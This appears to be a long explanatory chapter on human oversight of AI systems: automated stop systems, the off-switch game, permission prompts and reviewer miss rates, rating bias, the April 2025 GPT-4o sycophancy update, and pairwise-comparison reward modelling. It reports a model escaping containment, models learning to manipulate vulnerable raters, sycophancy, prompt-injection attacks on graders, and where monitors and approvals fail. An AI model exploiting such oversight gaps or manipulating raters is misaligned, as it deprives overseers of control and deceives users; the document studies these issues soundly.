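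In the timing model, a drop in the overseer's attention looks like a drop in λ. She stops the system later or not at all, and it may wrongly conclude that she has become more tolerant. Part of the channel's loss is therefore hard to detect from the stops alone.

### Automated stops in the laboratory

One response is to let software watch. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works:

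1. Monitoring models inspect the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, they raise an alert or pause the job directly.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if it does not.

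The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from temporarily stored permissions, and OpenAI aims to make the stop immediate. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests by default, whereas an ordinary stop button does nothing when its wire is cut. This default matters because stop mechanisms do fail. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch had failed in an incident that September.

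The 35 seconds start when a person or system decides to intervene, so they don't include the time needed to notice the fault. A model producing 100 tokens a second could write another 3,500 tokens after the decision. That delay matters little for a long training run but a great deal for an agent that can send a payment or delete a file in one step. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* therefore treats monitoring as one layer of defence, alongside sandboxes that contain models during research. A sandbox limits what a model can do before the stop takes effect.

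Automated monitors don't tire over a two-hour watch, but they can have blind spots of their own, as the Road Runner agent discovered.

### The off-switch game

A stop button also requires that the system leave it working. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a system would have a reason to leave the button working. In the game, a robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is.

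Suppose the invoice agent has an unusual invoice to pay. It estimates a 70 percent chance that the overseer would want it paid, in which case paying gains 4 points, and a 30 percent chance that she would not, in which case paying loses 6 points. The overseer knows which is true.

| The agent's choice | She wants it paid (70%) | She does not (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay without asking | +4 | −6 | +1.0 |
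| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the payment and wait | +4 | 0 | +2.8 |

Waiting is worth 1.8 points more than the next best choice, because she blocks the payment exactly when it would be harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human chooses rationally, and is strictly better if the robot also thinks the action could be either good or bad for the human. The robot gains because it learns from her decision which of these is true. If she pressed the button at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two choices.

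The result weakens when she makes mistakes. If she is equally likely to err in either case, the agent above does better by waiting only if she is right more than 61 percent of the time. An agent that is 95 percent sure she wants the invoice paid would need her to be right about 93 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the child an off switch. But by the same reasoning, a system that is confident and wrong will also assign little value to waiting.

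The original analysis of human error assumed that mistakes follow a particular pattern and that the robot's belief about the action's value is bell-shaped. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removed both assumptions and showed that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics of its beliefs and the human's errors. The assumption that asking takes none of the overseer's time is harder to drop. If asking took more than 1.8 points' worth of that time, the invoice agent in the table would do better to pay without asking.

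### When each side knows something different

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption and found that a robot with the same goals as a perfectly rational human may still do better not to wait for the human's decision.

In one of their examples, an assistant has code to delete some files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code is written for the older version ("legacy") or the newer one ("modern"). All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

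| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which code it has. She should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code would lose 1 point on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it would gain 2. The average payoff over all four cases is 1. The best plan is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code, which raises the average to 1.75. She then knows from a request that the code is modern, so she can safely agree on version 2.0.

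The problem here is that too little information reaches the human. If the assistant could add one bit to its request, stating which code it has, it could always ask and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that a system able to communicate everything it has observed can always defer to the human without loss. A system that already knows everything the human knows gains nothing by asking her.

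Between these extremes, partial improvements can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, this happens when the user sees the full version number instead of only its first digit, even though the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. It can also happen when the assistant is allowed a few more possible messages. The proofs show that such cases exist, not that they are common, and they assume a single decision and shared goals.

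More information never lowers the best achievable payoff as long as the user considers what she can infer from the assistant's decision to ask. If she judges each request as though the assistant had asked at random, learning more about her own computer can leave her worse off.

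## What do approvals and ratings let through?

An *approval* is a person's yes or no to an action an assistant proposes, such as deleting files. It comes before the action and can prevent it. A *rating*, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer, comes afterwards and can only influence what the system does later. Each of these signals carries at most one bit, and a rating from one to five stars carries at most about 2.3 bits.

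### Hits, misses and false alarms

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to the oversight of AI. The theory sorts a reviewer's decisions into four kinds. Rejecting a faulty run is a *hit*, and approving it is a *miss*. Rejecting a sound run is a *false alarm*, and approving it is a correct approval.

The theory separates two things that affect these outcomes. As *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) explains, *sensitivity* (d′) measures how well the reviewer distinguishes faulty work from sound work, while her *threshold* (c) is how much evidence of a problem she needs before she rejects. In the standard version of the theory,

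d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) and c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes 1.

Suppose 20 of the invoice agent's 1,000 runs are faulty, the same 2 percent as before. The second and third reviewers in this table have the same sensitivity (d′ = 2) and differ only in their thresholds.

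| Reviewer | Faulty runs rejected (of 20) | Sound runs rejected (of 980) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 98.0% |
| Rejects only when almost certain | 3 | 1 | 98.2% |
| Rejects on moderate suspicion | 17 | 156 | 84.1% |

The second reviewer looks excellent but misses 17 of the 20 faults. The third makes many more mistakes, but her decisions carry about 0.03 bits of information per run about whether the run was faulty, compared with 0.01 for the second. She is also more useful to the firm if a missed fault costs it more than about 11 times as much as a needless rejection.

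She may well start to let more through, though, because only one in ten of her rejections is correct and colleagues will keep telling her that she has held up a sound payment. Rarity may have this effect even without complaints. When targets are rare, people miss more of them, as in Wolfe's experiments. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they also raise fewer false alarms, which indicates a higher threshold. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, and that it has been hard to reduce. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of real targets in cancer screening and baggage checks well below 1 percent.

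### Approving each action

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Even a perfect reviewer of the invoice agent would approve 98 percent of its runs. To measure how much reviewers miss, someone has to plant faults and count how many the reviewers approve.

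Anthropic ran coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers blocked only six commands that auto mode allowed, so using both together would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point over auto mode alone.

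The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the check would block a safe one.

People also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to more than 40 percent among users with 750 sessions of experience. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns to around 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a move from checking every step to watching and stepping in. The data fit that reading, but many interruptions had nothing to do with catching faults, such as the 17 percent that came when Claude was slow, stuck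 or doing too much.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't always review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Among the others, 67 percent did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70 percent) than those who knew of none (43 percent). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more. The survey relied on developers' descriptions of their own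 habits, and they may have overstated their care.

Approval prompts sometimes give the overseer too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command instead of its effect on the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

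People did better in one simulation where prompts described consequences in plain language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a scripted day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6 percent of these and allowed 94 percent of the actions the task required. The tasks differed too much from Anthropic's to credit the wording alone for the better results. Still, 35 percent of participants let the assistant read private messages, and 88 percent let it make an unrequested call to the airport.

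Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group approved 67 percent of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40 percent in the group that decided on everything. Fewer prompts didn't make people more careful. The comparison is imperfect because each person's rules determined which actions they saw, and some people in the rules group weren't randomly assigned to it.

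### Plans and finished results

An overseer can also approve a plan before the agent starts, or the result after it finishes. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. The entropy formula gives at most 0.96 bits for a reply to a plan and 0.19 for a reply to a permission request. Some of that extra information is about taste, since a user may reject a sound plan because she wants a different approach.

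A good plan can still be carried out badly. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong detail in a later command. It also notes that asking about an irreversible action after taking it only notifies the user. For the invoice agent, the three points of approval expose different faults:

| Fault | Plan | Each action | Finished result |
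|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | No, unless the plan lists amounts | Yes, if she compares the prompt with the invoice | Yes, but after payment |
| Wrong account | No, unless the plan lists accounts | Yes, if she checks the supplier's details | Yes, but after payment |
| Skipped check | Yes, if the plan omits it | Rarely, because a missing step produces no prompt | Rarely |
| Forbidden file | Yes, if the plan names the file | Yes, before the agent opens it | No |
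| False log entry | No | Only if she approves log entries and knows what happened | Only against another record |

Helping to plan a task doesn't necessarily improve people's judgement later. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people edited an agent's plan for everyday tasks and then went through its execution step by step. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) summarize the result in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, writing that involvement in planning did not produce appropriate trust.

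Reviewers can miss errors in finished work that looks right. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Some defects were silent, meaning the code still passed the checks supplied with the task. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of 71 silent defects. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases they missed. Time spent was a better sign of success than confidence. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not.

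A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These samples are small, and some tasks were much harder than others.

Better displays have had mixed results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed an interface for checking a web-browsing agent's answers. It listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each to the evidence. Twelve participants judged 77 percent of answers correctly with it and 73 percent with the standard display, which the researchers did not consider a meaningful improvement. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 without it. In an earlier test, people often accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps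 looked reasonable.

### One mark for several qualities

A yes or no also combines the overseer's judgments about everything she cares about into one answer. Suppose an answer can pass or fail on each of five qualities, such as accuracy, tone and length, and she rejects it if any one fails. There are 32 combinations of passes and failures, and a rejection rules out only the one in which every quality passes. If all 32 were equally likely, the system would need five bits to identify the combination, and after a rejection it would still need 4.95. Rating each step instead of the whole result helps locate a fault but doesn't show which quality failed.

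A score can also be ambiguous. Three stars might mean that an answer was accurate but rude, or charming but wrong. When asked to approve the agent's suggestion, some participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to propose an alternative, because they could not express what they wanted by accepting or rejecting it.

Raters also reward qualities that are easy to see. Suppose they notice a factual error 30 percent of the time and otherwise give a confident answer a thumbs-up, so a confident wrong answer gets a thumbs-up 70 percent of the time. If they dislike hedging enough to give a cautious, correct answer a thumbs-up only 60 percent of the time, training on their ratings will favour the wrong answer. Collecting more ratings would not fix this, because it would only measure the two rates more precisely.

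Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found evidence of this bias in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023). They generated answers that varied in assertiveness and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. The crowdworkers were less likely to spot factual errors in assertive answers. The researchers also found that overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy, and they reported preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues examined data used to train reward models and reported in 2024 that people were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty.

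People usually lack an answer key, so they tend to judge a system by what they expected it to do. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, on websites built to manipulate their visitors. They could let each recording continue or reject what the agent was doing, and they typically intervened at the first unexpected behaviour, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. They avoided the manipulation more often than people doing the tasks themselves on 10 of the 16 websites, equally often on four and less often on two.

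One of the two was a site that misled visitors into thinking they had to register. Only 25 percent of people supervising the agent avoided it, compared with 40 percent of people working alone. Several of those working alone considered compulsory registration normal. People may not object to a familiar fault, since it matches what they expect.

Expectations also make scores hard to compare. If three stars means "about what I expected", a system that improves steadily may keep getting three stars as its users come to expect more. Two users can give the same answer different scores because one had used a better system the day before. These are inferences from how people supervise agents. The effects would matter most where developers pool ratings from many users over a long period.

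### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It considered the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but user feedback can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Changes to the model's use of memory and fresher data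 may also have contributed, so the effect of the ratings alone is unclear.

OpenAI's tests before release failed to catch the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. It also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one, and the users seemed to like the new one. This test could hardly reveal that users were rewarding the wrong thing, because it relied on the same users' reactions. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

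In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A person can click thumbs-up on advice to quit her job long before she learns whether it was good. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user tests look good.

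### Models that learn to manipulate raters

Five months before that update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) had shown in simulation that this could go much further. Williams and Carroll trained language models to earn good ratings from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, models learned to recognize and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

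Average approval would do little to reveal such behaviour. If manipulation raised approval among the vulnerable 2 percent of users from 80 to 100 percent, approval across all users would rise by only 0.4 percentage points, which a developer would see as a slight improvement. In a reviewer's random sample of conversations, about 98 percent would come from users the model treated well.

The researchers also tried adding safety training and using other language models to filter out harmful conversations. These measures helped in some settings but made things worse in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the experiments don't show how often real people would reward such behaviour. The GPT-4o update was a later, milder case with real users, though it gave no evidence that the model singled out vulnerable people.

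### When approval is worth asking for

Approvals still have advantages. They take seconds to give when the action is simple, and unlike ratings, they can prevent irreversible harm. The agent also waits for approval, so the overseer doesn't have to react in time, as she would to stop a run already under way.

Approvals work best when the system asks rarely and the stakes are high. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents using its models, Claude classified only 0.8 percent as apparently irreversible. An agent that asked only about those would interrupt its user about eight times in 1,000 actions.

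Selecting which runs to review also changes the base rate of faults among them. Suppose an automated check flags 50 of the invoice agent's 1,000 runs, including 15 of the 20 faulty ones. The reviewer who rejects on moderate suspicion would then reject about 13 faulty runs and six sound ones. Two-thirds of her rejections would be correct, up from one in ten, so she would have less reason to raise her threshold. Reading the logs would take 9 to 15 hours instead of 183 to 300. But she would never see the five faulty runs the check missed.

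Developers already use several ways to reserve approval for important steps. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. A sandbox can also remove the need to ask about actions that stay inside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's approval prompts by 84 percent, though the protection depends on configuring the sandbox correctly.

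The remaining prompts need to show what will change. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected line-by-line code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files. People supervising Operator's recorded tasks almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, for instance before placing an order. But the session lasted only an hour and included few such requests, so it provides little evidence about whether people would still check after hundreds of them.

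Automated checks can replace many routine approvals, but they make mistakes too. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constantly asking people for approval is unsafe, but points out that Anthropic's check let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems.

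## What do pairwise comparisons reveal and miss?

To compare two of the invoice agent's runs, the overseer only has to say which is better. She doesn't have to decide what three stars means or be able to do the work herself. These advantages made comparisons the standard form of human feedback for training language models.

People often give different scores because they interpret the scale differently, so *UI-Bench* (2025), a test of AI tools that build apps, uses designers' comparisons instead. Comparisons can be much more accurate than scores. In an experiment that *SoK* (2026) describes, practising attorneys judged legal answers of three quality levels. Their comparisons recovered the order almost perfectly, while their scores against a list of criteria barely did. Christiano, Leike and colleagues argued in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that comparisons also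 suit behaviour that people can recognize but not demonstrate. For example, few people could steer a robot with many joints and a nonhuman body, but most can tell which of two movements looks better.

### The Bradley-Terry model

A comparison names a winner, but training needs a score. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects the two:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

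This is the exponential choice rule with two options and β set to 1. Suppose run A has a reward of 3.0 and run B a reward of 1.8. The difference is 1.2, exp(−1.2) is about 0.30, and 1/1.30 is about 0.77, so the overseer should prefer A about 77 percent of the time. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

Training a reward model reverses the calculation, inferring scores from choices. The reward model scores each output, and the formula turns each pair of scores into the probability of each choice. The penalty for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of the overseer's actual choice. In the example, it is 0.26 if she picked A and 1.46 if she picked B. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty.

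### The 2017 backflip

Christiano and colleagues used this model to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The robot started by moving at random. From time to time, a person watched two clips of it, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one closer to a backflip. The person could also call the clips equal or say they couldn't be compared. A reward model learned from these answers while the robot trained on the reward model's scores and produced new clips. The system chose pairs of clips on which several versions of the reward model disagreed.

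After about 900 comparisons, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat the flip. The comparisons took less than an hour, during which the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a less elegant flip.

The researchers made the backflip comparisons themselves, so they knew exactly what they wanted. Contractors did well on many other tasks, taking three to five seconds per comparison, but their feedback did not get the agent past the first level of the game Qbert. The researchers suspected that short clips of that game were confusing.

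### How developers collect comparisons now

Large developers buy many of their comparisons. Lambert describes a typical small contract, worth about $500,000, in which a supplier delivers weekly batches over six weeks and the developer expects to throw out more of the early data than of the later data. Comparisons also come from public websites. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) released 6,858 votes from a site where people request a web page, try the versions built by two unnamed models and choose one. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a similar service that the French government runs for French speakers, and warns that some users may not read both answers before voting.

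Developers can train a reward model on the comparisons, or they can skip the reward model and use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the language model directly to favour the chosen answers over the rejected ones.

AI judges now make many of the comparisons. According to Lambert, academic studies find that AI-labelled preferences work about as well as human ones, yet leading developers still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) describes a small experiment that needed little data and training time. An AI judge compared 382 pairs of answers, seeing each pair in both orders, and the researchers kept the 307 pairs on which it chose the same answer both times. They trained a small model on 89 of these pairs in 4.5 minutes. In a blind test on new prompts, its answers won 18 comparisons, lost two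 and tied four.

Like people, AI judges often do better at comparing than at scoring. The judge in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) used only about 20 different scores, which left 67 percent of pairs tied. When it had to choose between two answers, it picked the better one 66 percent of the time if the difference was small and 94 percent if it was large. But a forced choice can produce a winner where there is no real difference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two older OpenAI models whose scores for the two answers differed by less than half a point out of ten on average. When made to choose, the models often picked a different winner when asked again. Judges can also favour an answer because of its position, so *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) recommends averaging over both orders.

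### Faults that both options share

Suppose the invoice agent skips a check in both runs, and the overseer would take 5 points off each for it. The difference in reward stays the same:

(r(A) − 5) − (r(B) − 5) = r(A) − r(B).

Her choice therefore gives no information about the skipped check. More generally, comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Bias Substitution*. A developer can't take a high score from a reward model to mean that an answer is good enough to release, because the score only ranks that answer against others to the same prompt.

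A pair in which one run performs the check and the other skips it would expose the fault. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) makes this point about answers to users with mistaken beliefs. Only "mixed pairs", in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects her, can change how the reward model values agreement relative to correction. If a system always makes the same mistake, its own outputs contain no mixed pairs, so someone has to write the better version.

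Another remedy is to ask for an absolute judgement alongside the comparison. An overseer who can answer "both are unacceptable" can report a shared fault that she notices. Calling the two runs equal doesn't report the fault, because two excellent runs can also be equal.

### Strength of preference

A single comparison doesn't show whether the overseer barely preferred run A or thought run B was a disaster. The Bradley-Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose one run over the other. If they prefer A 95 percent of the time, A scores 2.9 points higher than B. The gap is 4.6 points at 99 percent and 6.9 at 99.9 percent. Distinguishing 99 percent from 99.9 percent would take hundreds of judgements of the same pair, but most preference datasets contain only one per pair.

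Chains of comparisons help measure large differences. If people prefer A to B 88 percent of the time and B to C 88 percent of the time, each gap is 2 points, so A is 4 points better than C, even if nobody compares A with C directly.

However, how consistently people choose one answer shows how easy a difference is to see, which may have little to do with how much it matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone would prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice. A Bradley-Terry model would give both improvements the same weight.

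Pairwise comparisons record which answer people prefer but not by how much, which can lead a developer to choose the wrong model. In one of Whitfill and Slocum's examples, model A corrects a medical error, an improvement worth 100 points, while model B makes two stylistic improvements worth 0.2 points each, so model B wins two comparisons out of three. They prove that no method using only the direction of people's preferences can always find the best model. Sun and Shen argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) that the order of answers is enough if the developer only needs to pick the best answer to one prompt. But training makes trade-offs across prompts, and training with two reward models that rank every pair identically can still produce models that behave differently.

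Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgements from five annotators, who estimated that naming an amount made each comparison take 6 to 10 percent longer. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. This test favours the model trained on amounts, because it had to predict the same kind of answer it was trained on, but models trained on amounts also did better on a separate benchmark. The annotators did not actually pay, so they may have overstated the amounts.

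A simpler remedy is a *margin*, the minimum gap the reward model should leave between its scores for two answers. The overseer scores both answers or says how much better one is, and a larger difference sets a larger margin. Training then penalizes the reward model more when its gap is smaller than the margin. Lambert reports that Meta used margins for its Llama 2 models but dropped them for Llama 3 after seeing the benefits diminish at larger scale. Most developers who collect such ratings keep only which answer was preferred.

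People can also rank several answers at once. A ranking of four answers gives the order within all six pairs and carries up to 4.6 bits, compared with one bit for a single comparison. It also roughly indicates how strong each preference is, because the gap in quality is probably larger between answers two places apart than between neighbors. But the ranking won't reveal a fault that all four answers share.

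### Several criteria in one choice

A comparison, like an approval, doesn't show which quality decided it. With enough comparisons, a reward model can separate the qualities if they vary independently. But if careful runs nearly always have long logs, the model may learn to reward length instead of care.

Some priorities don't show up in comparisons at all. Suppose the firm wants small suppliers to wait no longer for payment, on average, than large ones. Whether the agent should pay one small supplier today then depends on how it treats the other suppliers, but a comparison of two ways to handle one invoice leaves that out. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that priorities of the most strongly interdependent kind cannot be detected from such comparisons, even if the learning system allows for their existence. Flanigan and Si propose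 asking people to state those priorities directly.

A forced choice can also hide an internal conflict. In one of Flanigan and Si's examples, a person must choose whether a runaway trolley should spare her mother or 1,000 strangers. If she is torn, she may answer arbitrarily, and the system will treat her answer as a preference. In simulations, letting people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed. Ties can therefore be informative, but *Interaction-as-a-Judge* removed all of them to improve the quality of its dataset.

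Developers can also ask about each criterion separately. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, such as "checks the supplier's details before paying", that a person or AI judge uses to grade each answer. Since the judge grades each answer on its own, a rubric can catch a fault that both answers share. It also lets developers see how much each criterion counts. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers had a language model choose between answers using Anthropic's written principles for Claude, then estimated how much each criterion had influenced its choices. Agreeing with the user had counted in an answer's favour, although the principles discourage sycophancy. Because agreement was a separate criterion, the researchers could penalize it, which substantially reduced how much the trained models changed their opinion of a text to match the user's.

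Rubrics have weaknesses too. *SoK* notes that they miss some fundamental errors. It also cites attacks that put instructions to the grader inside an answer and succeeded 57 percent of the time on average. A rubric takes more effort to write than a short reason for each choice. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), AI-written rubrics were about 7.7 times as long as the one- or two-sentence reasons people gave.

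### Disagreement between people

Most reward models get no information about who made each comparison. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this kind of missing information *hidden context*. It includes anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as their income or the instructions they received.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. It can mention the Pell Grant, a US government grant for students from low-income families. Suppose two wealthier students prefer an answer that leaves the grant out, because they can't receive it, while a third student needs the money. The answer without the grant wins two-thirds of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it 0.69 points higher and the chatbot learns to stop mentioning the grant.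 Suppose the wealthier students would each lose 1 point by reading about the grant, and the third would gain 10. Mentioning it would then be better by 8 points in total, but the comparisons would be the same if the third student gained only half a point. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always show which option is best on average.

They also prove that, if every pair is equally likely to come up, Bradley-Terry ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule based on how often each option beats the others. This can give surprising results. Suppose the chatbot has two more answers, both clumsy versions of the one that mentions the grant:

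| Answer | Rank for each wealthier student | Rank for the third student | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the grant | 1 | 4 | 67% |
| Explains the grant clearly | 2 | 1 | 78% |
| Explains it at length | 3 | 2 | 44% |
| Explains it confusingly | 4 | 3 | 11% |

The clear explanation now has the highest reward, although none of the students has changed their mind about the first two answers. Two of the three still prefer the answer without the grant to every alternative. People can also manipulate the result by misreporting their preferences. If one wealthier student pretended to like the clear explanation least, its share would fall to 56 percent and the answer without the grant would win again.

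Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that reward models estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Developers can take a wide range as a sign that people may be judging by different standards. They tested this on a dataset in which half of the choices were about helpfulness and half about avoiding harm. They gave the reward models pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful behaviour. A standard model scored the harmful answer higher 25 percent of the time. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its range reduced this to 13 percent and lowered accuracy at judging helpfulness by only 2 percentage points. This cautious rule makes sense for safety, but it could also suppress an answer that a few people badly need and others dislike.

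### The choice of pairs

The invoice agent makes a mistake in one run out of 50, so only 4 percent of random pairs contain one faulty run and one sound run. For one of the five kinds of fault, the figure is 0.8 percent. In the other 99.2 percent of pairs, the overseer's choice gives no information about whether they mind that fault.

*Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) studies robots learning many types of movement, such as running and jumping. It proves that the chance that a comparison is informative about a relevant type falls in proportion to the number of types. The chance does not fall if people name the type of movement instead of comparing examples.

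The timing of comparisons also matters. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and its rallies went on indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of the game from the early clips. Collecting new comparisons throughout training fixed this.

In theory, unlimited comparisons constrain a reward function more than other signals do, but developers can collect only a small sample. Even a large sample can produce a misleading reward model if no set of scores fits everyone's choices. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that the best-fitting scores then depend on which pairs people saw. The clumsy explanations of the grant had this effect.

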